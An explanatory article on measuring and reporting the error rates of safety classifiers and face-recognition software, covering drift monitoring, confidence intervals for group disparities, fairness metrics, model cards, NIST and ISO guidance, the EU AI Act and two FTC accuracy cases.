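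The share of inputs that the classifier flags is easy to track, but it reveals false alarms much better than misses. In the chatbot example, the guard flags 10,940 of every million requests. If its false positive rate doubled, it would flag 20,930. If it instead missed half of all harmful requests, it would flag 10,490, a 4% drop that could easily go unnoticed amid normal daily variation. Sandoval and Topcu note that if a new kind of harmful request arrives and the guard lets all of it through, the number of flags does not change.

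Leong's monitor watches all the scores instead of only the flags. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from before and calculates

D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)| for any score s,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set on unchanged traffic.

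In 800 simulated runs with four classifiers, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes. When it used the latest 100 scores, it detected them about 40 inputs after they began, on average. But most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so an alarm showed that the scores had changed but not that the classifier had become less accurate. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the operator recalibrated the monitor. The monitor would also miss rare harm, because a new kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic can change the true distribution of scores by at most 0.001, far too little to notice in 100 scores.

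Sandoval and Topcu's add-on can also serve as a monitor, because it estimates how often the guard's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are wrong. In simulations, they gradually added prompts from a category of harm that the add-on hadn't been trained on. It raised an alarm for all ten categories tested, but typically only once the new prompts made up 11.5% of traffic. Updating the add-on with a limited number of newly labeled cases after an alarm restored performance to near its earlier level in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. The other 21 episodes would have required more labels or retraining the guard. The method needs access to the guard's internal signals, which customers of commercial moderation services usually don't have.

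To learn the actual error rates, people have to review a sample of requests. A random sample of flagged requests gives the precision. Misses are much harder to estimate, since only about one in 20,000 of the requests that the example guard lets through is harmful. Reviewers can sample a larger share of the requests that scored just below the threshold, then scale up the number of harmful ones they find. If they review one in ten of these requests and find four harmful ones, they can estimate a total of 40 in that range.

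Harmful requests with low scores remain hard to count. Suppose 979,000 requests are far below the threshold, and reviewers check 1,000 of them and find nothing harmful. The group could still contain as many as about 2,900 harmful requests. Harmful requests in an unfamiliar format may well be among them, because a classifier can wrongly give them very low scores. User reports and a second classifier of a different kind can help find examples, but neither provides a random sample for calculating recall.

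Operators can also write new test prompts at regular intervals and keep them private. This keeps the prompts themselves out of training data, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that a model may still have seen the public material on which a private test is based. Prompts adapted from a well-known collection of harmful requests would have this problem.

Continuing to run the old private set alongside the new one helps explain a drop in recall. If recall falls only on the new prompts, people are probably asking for different things or using different words. If it falls on both sets, the cause is more likely a change in the system, such as a software update or a different threshold.

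## How should differences between groups be measured?

When the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the police search software at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for white volunteers. But the test included only 60 Black women, and a different 60 might have produced a different rate. Before comparing groups, an evaluator needs to know how much each rate could vary by chance.

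### What a test without errors can show

Suppose a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

If a guard model wrongly flags none of 300 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. If the 300 prompts are spread evenly over ten languages, the rate in any one language could be almost 10%. These limits come from the rule of three, which says that when there are no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the error rate p is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

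The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but prompts by the same person tend to have similar topics and wording. If the guard wrongly flags one of them, it will probably flag others. The same is true of prompts made from one template, or several photos of one face. When each person contributes m cases, and the results of two cases from the same person have a correlation of ρ, n cases contain as much information as

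n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 30 people write ten prompts each and ρ is 0.2. The 300 prompts are then worth about 107 independent ones, and the upper bound for a test without errors rises from 1% to 2.8%. If ρ were 1, the 300 prompts would be worth only 30, one for each person.

### How certain are the police figures?

NPL ran about ten searches per volunteer, or roughly 590 for the 60 Black women. If these had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% rate would have been about 1.2 percentage points. NPL gives 2.6 points, which suggests that it allowed for repeated photos of the same person. By the formula above, the 590 searches gave only about as much precision as 130 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 5% to 15%.

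For white volunteers, the standard error of the false positive rate was 0.04 points, the same as the rate itself. This happens when all the errors come from one person, and here there was probably only one false positive. One in about 1,640 searches is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.002% to 0.34%, even if the searches were independent. The rate for Black women was about 250 times the rate for white volunteers, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 30 to several thousand. The difference between the rates is much more certain, at about 5 to 15 percentage points, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the rate for Black women.

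The software returned no false positives at this threshold for the 86 white men. If their searches were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the false positive rate. If each man's searches always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 3.5%. The laboratory's error-free test of Idemia's software needs the same caution. Its upper bound of 0.08% assumed that every search involved a different person. If each of the 401 people were counted as one independent trial, the bound would be about 0.75%.

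NPL considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This makes it easier to pass a small test than a large one, because a small test can detect only large differences. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The difference was just short of significant (p = 0.051), so the software would count as equitable by this criterion. But the true gap could be anything from zero to about 14 points. To show that a system treats two groups similarly, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval is below that limit.

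### Testing many groups at once

At the usual 5% significance level, one in twenty comparisons between groups with identical error rates will appear to show a difference. With 12 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 12 would need a p-value below about 0.004.

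NPL made 12 main comparisons, six for correct identifications and six for false positives. It acknowledged that making many comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real, but decided it did not need to correct for this, noting that stricter tests are more likely to miss real differences. With the correction, the differences by ethnicity and the gap in false positives between Black women and Black men would still be significant. The difference in false positives between women and men overall (3.8% and 1.5%, p = 0.025) would not be, and the overall comparison of age groups (p = 0.005) would narrowly miss significance.

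The laboratory also chose to test false positives at a threshold of 0.8 because the differences were visible there. At 0.85, they were too small to be statistically significant. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results makes false findings more likely, although this is less of a concern for the largest differences, which had p-values below 0.001.

*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) proposes a margin of error that accounts for both repeated photos and multiple groups. A computer draws people at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps each person's results together. It then recalculates every group's miss rate and records the largest change in any group's rate. After thousands of repetitions, the evaluator sets the margin so that the largest change rarely exceeds it. A group counts as different only if its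 rate differs from the overall rate by more than this margin.

The margin grows with the number of groups. In simulations with 400 people, ten attempts each and a miss rate of 2.5%, the largest change stayed below 1.8 points in 95% of repetitions with three groups, and below 3.0 points with six. Tripling the number of people reduced these margins to 1.0 and 1.6 points.

The researchers also applied the method to mugshots of 13,160 people. The overall miss rate was 3.0%, and group rates between 2.0% and 3.9% were within the margin. The rates for white people (5.3%) and women (5.7%) were above this range. The rates for three age groups, from 2.4% to 3.5%, were within it, so the test did not establish a difference by age.

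Reporting only the worst group's result can also suggest a serious disparity where none exists. Suppose a guard has a true false positive rate of 1% for every group, and an evaluator tests it on 50 groups with 200 harmless prompts each. The groups will average two false alarms each. But in about three-quarters of such tests, the worst group will have five or six, for a rate of 2.5% or 3%. About seven groups will have none.

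Testing the worst group on new prompts would reveal the mistake, since its error rate would probably fall back to about 1%. If new prompts are too expensive, the evaluator can use half of the existing ones to find the worst group and the other half to measure its error rate.

### One number for several groups

When there are dozens of groups, readers often want a single figure for the size of the differences. NIST publishes several such figures for each algorithm in its one-to-one face-recognition test. They include the worst group's false match rate divided by the best group's, by the mean across all groups, and by the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n rates). Another measure is the absolute gap, which is the worst rate minus the best.

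The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every group with every other. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and a mean rate of x̄, the version used here is

G = n / (n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the rates are equal and 1 if only one group has any errors. NIST describes its Gini column as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean. Taken literally, this description omits the 2 in the denominator and gives higher values, so readers should check the formula before comparing figures from different sources.

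This table applies the measures to four imaginary algorithms, each tested on four groups. A lower value means smaller differences.

| Algorithm | False match rates of the four groups | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ mean | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gap in points | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 1%, 1%, 4% | 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| B | 1%, 1%, 4%, 4% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.8% | 8 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
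| D | 0.01%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 100 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Algorithms B, C and D each rank first outright on at least one measure. C has the smallest gap, B has the lowest ratio to the geometric mean, and D has the lowest Gini coefficient and the lowest ratio to the ordinary mean. A ties with B for the lowest ratio of worst to best.

Replacing A with C would reduce false matches by 80% to 90% for every group, yet the disparity would be larger on every measure except the gap. B has a high error rate for two groups, compared with one for A, but its gap and worst-to-best ratio are the same as A's, and its other measures are lower. D has a worst-to-best ratio of 100 only because one group has hardly any errors.

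If that group had no errors, both the ratio and the ratio to the geometric mean would be undefined. Schuckers and colleagues solved this in their simulations by replacing zero with 1.5 / n, the midpoint between zero and the rule-of-three bound, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement. In their simulation with 400 people and six groups, the 95th percentile of the largest change in any group's rate was a factor of 290, compared with 2.7 for three groups.

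Some formulas combine group differences in false matches and misses. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) examines two of them using the error rates of 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 test. The fairness discrepancy rate, from the Swiss institute Idiap, is 1 minus a weighted average of the gaps between groups in false-match and miss rates. The inequity rate, from NIST scientists, takes the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's for each type of error, raises each ratio to the power of its weight, and multiplies the results.

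Suppose false match rates range from 0.001% to 0.1% across groups, miss rates range from 1% to 2%, and both errors have equal weight. The fairness discrepancy rate is then 0.9945, where 1 is perfectly fair. Eliminating the hundredfold difference in false matches would raise it only to 0.9950, because false matches are so rare that the gap between groups barely affects the score. The same change would cut the inequity rate from 14 to 1.4, but that measure has no upper limit and is undefined if a group has no errors.

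Howard and colleagues set three criteria for a measure: both kinds of error should contribute to it in an intuitive way, it should have recognizable reference points such as a minimum and maximum, and it should still work when a group has no errors. Neither formula met all three, so they proposed one based on Gini coefficients. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) tested three measures on software that recognizes voices and found that the Gini-based one was again the only one to meet the criteria. But the criteria concern how easy a measure is to use and interpret, so meeting them does not establish whether C is fairer than A.

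NIST considered five criteria in 2022 and found that no measure met its needs perfectly, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for misses, but scores for false matches ranged from about 6 to over 300. The developer Corsight claimed leadership in reducing bias after achieving equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups. By NIST's measure, its algorithm scored 1.01 for misses but 20.63 for false matches, which means the worst group's false match rate was still about 20 times the geometric mean.

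ISO/IEC (2024), the international standard for measuring such differences, includes both the geometric-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard requires rates for each group but does not prescribe a single summary measure.

More recent research supports that choice. The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness measures under a range of real-world conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* concludes that the right measure depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, summarizes the result as no single measure being able to reliably assess demographic bias. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a product is certified. For example, the imaginary algorithm D would easily pass a limit on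 the Gini coefficient that C would fail, although C makes fewer errors for three of the four groups.

### Equal error rates and equal precision

Even an evaluator who knows the exact error rates has to decide which measure should be equal across groups. Suppose 1% of younger users' requests to a chatbot are harmful, but only 0.1% of older users' requests are. A guard with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate for both groups treats them equally in that a harmless request has the same chance of being flagged whoever sends it. But a flag on an older user's request is more likely to be wrong, because precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, is 8.7% for older users and 49% for younger ones.

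Better calibration or more training data cannot remove this conflict unless the guard stops making errors of at least one kind. The precision formula can be rewritten as

precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)).

If a guard has the same recall and false positive rate for two groups but the prevalence of harmful content differs between them, its precision must also differ. The exceptions are a guard with no false positives, whose precision is 100% for both groups, and one that catches nothing harmful.

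To give both groups a precision of 49% without changing recall, the operator would have to reduce older users' false positive rate to 0.1%. A harmless request from a younger user would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as one from an older user. Raising younger users' false positive rate to about 10% would also equalize precision, at 8.7%, but would only make the guard worse for them.

A similar conflict affects scores. If a guard is well calibrated for a group, its average score for that group equals the group's prevalence p. Call the average score a for harmful requests and b for harmless ones. Then

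p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).

Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same prevalence, unless the guard gives every harmful request a 1 and every harmless one a 0. With averages of 0.8 and 0.05, for example, the scores can be calibrated only for a group in which 20% of requests are harmful. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published versions of these results in 2016.

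Much of the interest in measuring differences between groups came from COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Howard and colleagues cite an analysis that found COMPAS wrongly rated African-American defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

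Which comparison matters more depends on what happens after a flag. If the guard blocks flagged requests automatically, the false positive rate measures how often harmless users will be blocked. If reviewers treat a flag as evidence against someone, they also need to know the precision for that person's group, or they will trust flags on older users' requests too much.

### A separate threshold for each group

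An operator could reduce some differences by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the example where one group's scores were all one unit higher, this gave both groups the same recall and false positive rate.

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) strongly discourages evaluators from setting a separate threshold for each group to maximize its accuracy, because this makes software look fairer than it is. The ISO/IEC standard recommends one threshold for all groups. If the operator uses several thresholds, the evaluator should test those.

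But separate thresholds have serious drawbacks for operators too. The operator has to know each person's group, so someone must record their race or sex, or use software to infer it from a photo. Many people belong to more than one group, or to none on the list. In a face search, the person in the picture and the person in the database may belong to different groups, so the operator would need a rule for which threshold applies.

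People may also object to treating two requests with the same score differently because of who sent them. When the groups are based on race or sex, this may be illegal, even if the aim is to equalize errors. Separate thresholds for languages are less controversial, since they don't depend on who sent the request.

Error rates are hard to measure in small groups. By the rule of three, showing that false positives are below 0.1% in each of 50 groups would take about 3,000 independent harmless cases per group without an error, or 150,000 in total. With fewer cases, thresholds set separately for each group would partly reflect chance, and some groups would be worse off than with a shared threshold.

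Another approach adjusts the scores before applying a shared threshold, as in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026). For example, software can sort faces into clusters by appearance and estimate, for each cluster, how likely a given score is to indicate a real match. Nobody has to record race. But the method still applies different cutoffs to the original scores of people who look different, so it addresses the practical objections better than the ethical one.

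None of these methods helps much if the classifier is worse at telling one group's cases apart, as the police software was with Black volunteers.

### Errors in the labels

All these calculations assume that the evaluator knows which group each case belongs to and what the right decision is. Face-recognition researchers often use software to infer people's demographic groups from photos. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that unreliable inference makes fairness estimates more biased and more variable.

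Random mistakes in assigning people to groups usually make differences between the groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 10% and 1%, and the software puts a fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%, so a tenfold difference will look about threefold. Small groups are especially affected. If a group makes up 5% of the test and the software wrongly adds 5% of everyone else to it, about half of the people counted in it will belong to other groups.

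Labeling errors can create an apparent gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a guard has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate in each of two languages. The labels in the first language are correct, but annotators in the second missed some harmful slang, so 20 of the 1,000 prompts they labeled harmless are in fact harmful. The guard will flag about 19 of these and 10 of the other 980, for an apparent false positive rate of 2.9%. It seems nearly three times as likely to flag harmless prompts in the second language because its correct flags on the mislabeled prompts are counted as false positives.

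Labeling errors can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless prompts in a dialect, and the annotators mislabel 90 of those 100 as harmful. The test will then show 10 false alarms among the 910 prompts labeled harmless, a rate of 1.1% instead of 10%. The other 90 will count as correct and may raise the guard's measured recall.

Even a few wrong labels can matter when errors are rare. If a face-recognition algorithm has a false match rate of one in 100,000, the measured rate can double if just one pair of photos in 100,000 shows the same person but is labeled as two people. NPL checked for mislabeled photos when a face in the background caused a false match. It also marked the eyes by hand in 28 pictures whose first results seemed anomalous, for instance because the software had not found the eyes. It could then repeat the search.

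Checking only surprising results can remove apparent errors, but it will not find decisions that the test wrongly counts as correct. In the dialect example, someone who reviewed only the 10 apparent false alarms would never see the 90 mislabeled prompts. The evaluator should therefore also take a random sample of the cases the classifier seemed to get right in each group and have people who know the dialect relabel them. Those people should not see the classifier's verdict or the original label.

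## What should a report on a safety classifier say?

An evaluator who has measured error rates carefully still has to decide which to publish. A guard model's developer usually makes that decision alone. In face analysis, NIST publishes the results and uses the same layout for every algorithm in a given type of test.

### NIST's report cards

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photos the developers have not seen. One NIST report card, last updated on April 11, 2026, covers daon_001, an age-estimation algorithm that the Irish company Daon submitted in November 2025. The results apply only to that version, so a shop that buys a later one can't rely on them.

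The card describes the four collections used in the test: visa photos from US consulates in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration interviews, and webcam pictures taken by border officers. In the border pictures, the eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in the visa photos, and many people are badly lit or not facing the camera. An operator can find the collection most like the pictures from its own cameras.

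For each collection, the card plots the share of 16-year-olds who would pass and the share of 25-year-olds who would have to prove their age, over a range of challenge ages. A shop that wants to challenge everyone who looks under 27 can find both error rates without asking Daon for another test. The card repeats the plots by sex and by six regions of birth, and gives the average error and the share of photos the software failed to process. It also includes estimates for the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost every day since 2000. These show how much one person's estimated age varies with hairstyle and lighting.

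Readers can misread even a detailed report. In its one-to-one face-recognition test, NIST lists false matches at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, but misses at a stricter threshold that gives 0.00001. The false matches also come from high-quality portraits, while the misses come from comparing portraits with border photos. If a buyer copied one figure from each table, the pair would not describe the system at any single threshold. NIST states both thresholds, so a careful reader can notice the difference.

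### The standard for demographic differences

ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to plan a test as well as how to report it. Before starting, the tester has to write down which groups and error rates the test will compare, how large a difference it should be able to detect, and how many people it needs. This makes it harder to pick a convenient group or measure afterwards.

The tester must also report any differences between the test and the conditions in which the system will run. The standard's reporting chapter has sections on the test population, the trade-off between errors, the policy for setting thresholds, and the handling of exceptions.

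The standard advises testers against working out people's groups from the same photos that the software compares. If a lens distorts some faces and the tester assigns people to groups by face width, the distortion could change both a person's group and the similarity score, linking the two for reasons unrelated to the people themselves. Testers should instead record each person's group when they take the photos. If they can't, they have to document how the method might have affected the results.

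The standard sets no limit on demographic differences, leaving that to regulators and buyers. A product can therefore have large differences even if its test fully conformed to the standard. The standard also excludes software that estimates age, gender or emotion, so it does not cover the Daon test, although much of its advice would still apply. According to the ISO/IEC catalog, the 2024 edition is due for revision.

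### What developers of guard models publish

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a template for such reports. A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, which data the developer tested it on, any decision thresholds used, and how the model performed for different groups and combinations of groups. The paper's example card for a smile detector gave false positive and false negative rates by age and gender, with confidence intervals, at a threshold of 0.5.

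Many developers now publish model cards or longer technical reports, but a long document may contain little about classification. In OpenAI's October 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, only two of the ten tables show how well the models classify content. The other eight cover the models' use as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI tested this use because anyone can download the models and might use them that way anyway.

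Some of the chatbot results resemble the missing information but don't supply it. One table gives scores in 14 languages, but they come from multiple-choice knowledge questions, and OpenAI notes that they do not directly measure classification. The fairness section reports a test of whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes. Neither result shows whether the models wrongly flag more harmless messages in Yoruba than in Spanish.

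The table compares OpenAI's report with the Daon report card. The last column gives examples from other publications on safety classifiers, mostly from 2026.

| Information | NIST's card for daon_001 | OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard | Another publication that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Errors over a range of challenge ages | Not given | *BanglaVeilGuard*: 0.43, or 0.35 in deployment |
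| Misses and false alarms separately | Yes | No, only F1 and multi-policy accuracy | Hu: both rates for four guards |
| Subgroups | Age, sex and region of birth | None for classification | OpenAI's moderation documentation: results for each category of harm |
| Origin of test data | Four collections, each described | Two public sets and an undescribed internal one | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*: overlap between training and test data |
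| Results on real traffic | Photos from real border checks, but not from shops | Not given | Zhang and Ren: 20,000 texts from a company's logs |

Other developers or researchers have published each of the missing items, so a lack of methods doesn't explain the gaps.

OpenAI's report also gives no confidence intervals. It describes one difference, between F1 scores of 82.9% and 82.8%, as not statistically significant, but does not give the uncertainty of larger differences. On OpenAI's internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b beat gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 percentage points. If the test had 500 inputs and the two models' errors were independent, that difference would be only about one standard error. The test would need about 2,000 inputs for it to be significant. OpenAI does not state the size of the test, so readers can't tell whether the difference is significant.

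Results for a single model may also differ from those for the whole system it is part of. OpenAI's own version of the classifier, Safety Reasoner, is too slow to check everything, so smaller and faster classifiers first select the content it should assess. As with the chatbot's two guards, harmful content that either stage misses gets through, so an operator who builds a similar system has to measure the recall of both stages together. OpenAI does not publish recall for either stage.

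*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), IBM's paper on its guard models, gives F1 and the area under the ROC curve for each of several public test sets in its main results. By area under the curve, the original Llama Guard did much better on ToxicChat than on the Aegis test set (0.955 against 0.852), but by F1 it did much worse (59.6% against 74.3%). The threshold may have suited ToxicChat badly, or ToxicChat may have contained fewer harmful prompts, which lowers F1. Recall and false positive rates, which the main results omit, would have shown which explanation was right.

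The paper gives more detail about where its training data came from. Three people labeled each of 7,000 prompts and answers, and the researchers combined their votes in two ways. Under the strict rule, a text counted as unsafe if at least two of the three said so, while under the relaxed rule one vote was enough. If each annotator has a 30% chance of calling a borderline prompt unsafe, the prompt has a 22% chance of counting as unsafe under the strict rule and a 66% chance under the relaxed one. A developer that labels its test data by vote should state the rule in its report, since a guard's error rates partly depend on it.

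### NIST's guidance on AI benchmarks

NIST has started to write voluntary guidance for testing language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on a draft called AI 800-2.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics and, according to ExecutiveGov, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in one test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of questions the test is meant to represent.

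If a guard model always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, rerunning a test of 500 harmless prompts will give the same false positive rate, say 1%, every time. The reruns don't make the rate on other prompts any more certain. A developer who ran the test ten times and reported no variation would be describing the benchmark accurately but misleading operators, who care about the prompts their own users will send.

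In AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose estimating this uncertainty with generalized linear mixed models, which also estimate the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A guard with an ability of 3 would be right on 95% of prompts of difficulty 0, but on only 12% of prompts of difficulty 5. If most of a test's prompts turned out to have difficulties near 0, a high accuracy would say little about harder ones. A prompt that all the best guards get wrong may be very hard, or it may have the wrong label, so it is worth a second look. The estimates are only as good as the assumption that one number can describe a guard's ability. WildGuard, which works well in English and fails in Tamil, would not fit it.

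Two other NIST efforts come closer to its work on faces. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests AI models on data it withholds from their developers, starting with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In August, NIST (2026) published a draft framework for assessing the real-world outcomes of AI systems and invited comments from people who write evaluation reports and people who use them, including procurement specialists.

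Little of this guidance is specific to safety classifiers. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Its general advice could still help measure a guard's false alarms on ordinary prompts, but it does not cover attempts to get past the guard or how to interpret the results.

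### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state their systems' accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use (Article 15). The instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate" (Article 13).

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as searching for people by their faces. The later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A guard model on a general-purpose chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, so its developer usually won't have to declare anything under Article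 15.

The Act also doesn't specify which metrics are relevant. A provider of face-search software could declare misses and false positives at several thresholds, or could try to declare only a figure like the 99.91% from the police test, which covered only people who were in the database. Technical standards or regulators may settle this later. Even a good declaration may never reach someone the software wrongly identifies, because it will go to the organization that uses the system.

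### Two American cases about advertised accuracy

US law does not generally require companies to publish error rates, but it forbids them from deceiving customers about those rates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied this rule to two companies, one selling an AI detector and the other face-recognition software. Both settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Workado advertised its AI detector as 98.3% accurate and charged up to $49 a month for it. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from a test on academic text.

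Workado offered the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and for text from other AI models as well as ChatGPT. It claimed that the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado had not tested the detector on such text, but the students had published tests of their model on non-academic writing. Their best accuracy on that writing was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado also presented false alarms as a strength, promising on its website that the detector would flag human writing "if it sounds robotic".

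The FTC then confused two measures in its press release. It gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that the product did "no better than a coin toss". But the 53% is recall. If half the texts in the students' test were AI-generated and both figures came from the same test, the detector must have wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The detector was still far worse than advertised, and useless to someone who needed to catch most AI-generated text, but its low rate of false accusations would matter to a student worried about being wrongly accused.

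Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3-0, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep this evidence, inform customers and submit compliance reports. The proposed order, described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), would also require the company to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and would last 20 years.

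IntelliVision, which makes face-recognition software for home security systems, claimed to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It had sent algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the results were public. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, points out that the algorithms were not among the best 100 by miss rate in December 2023, and that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

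The final order dates from January 13, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FTC issued final order in investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias*. IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or how it performs for different groups, and it needs competent and reliable testing for any such claim. FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists what the company has to document about each test:

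- the date, method and results
- the number of images and of different people in them, and where they came from
- any changes made to the images, for example to imitate different lighting
- any information collected about demographic groups and skin tone
- anything that calls the results into question

The order does not define bias. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported it but wrote that equal error rates are not necessarily the best definition, and that the question is open to philosophical and political dispute. He held IntelliVision responsible because it had used the word without explaining it. A customer could reasonably take "zero bias" to mean equal rates of false positives and misses, so the company needed evidence for that meaning too. Common fairness measures can rank the same algorithms differently, so a developer is safer publishing each group's error rates than claiming to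 be unbiased.

In both cases the FTC could draw on test results that were already public. For most guard models, no outside body publishes comparable results for each version. The agency still pursues false claims about AI, and in August 2026 it finalized orders against three firms over a marketing service that they said used AI for "active listening" (FTC, 2026). But such cases apply only to companies that make a claim, so a developer that publishes no error rates faces less risk from them than one that publishes wrong ones.

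### A half-page report

The left-hand column is a complete report on an imaginary guard with the 95% recall and 1% false positive rate used throughout the examples. The right-hand column explains each line. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Example Guard 2.1, tested in October 2026 under content policy 4 | A new version or policy can change every figure below. |
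| Use: screening prompts to a general chatbot in English and Tamil. Untested: answers, agent records, other languages | Good results on prompts do not carry over to new formats or languages. |
| Threshold: 2.33 | Both error rates depend on it. |
| Recall: 475 of 500 harmful prompts, 95% (93% to 97%) | This shows how much harm gets through. |
| False positives: 5 of 500 harmless prompts, 1% (0.3% to 2.3%) | This determines how many ordinary users the guard will block. |
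| At a threshold of 1.64: recall 99%, false positives 5% | Operators can see what catching more harm would cost. |
| English: recall 388 of 400, false positives 2 of 400. Tamil: recall 87 of 100, false positives 3 of 100 | The overall rates mostly reflect English. |
| Prompts: newly written by 1,000 people, one each, and kept out of training | The guard can't have memorized the prompts, and no writer counts twice. |
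| Labels: majority of three annotators who did not see the guard's verdict | Another rule could turn some correct decisions into errors. |
| No readable verdict: 4 harmful prompts, counted as misses | Leaving them out would raise recall. |
| Live traffic, September 2026: 1.1% of requests flagged; 87 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags correct, 8.7% (7% to 11%). Misses not measured | Precision depends on how rare harm is in use, which a balanced test can't show. |
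| After a flag: the chatbot refuses, and the user can ask for a human review | The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. |

The report leaves out the 97% accuracy figure because it would not help an operator decide anything. Anyone who wants the figure can calculate it from the counts.

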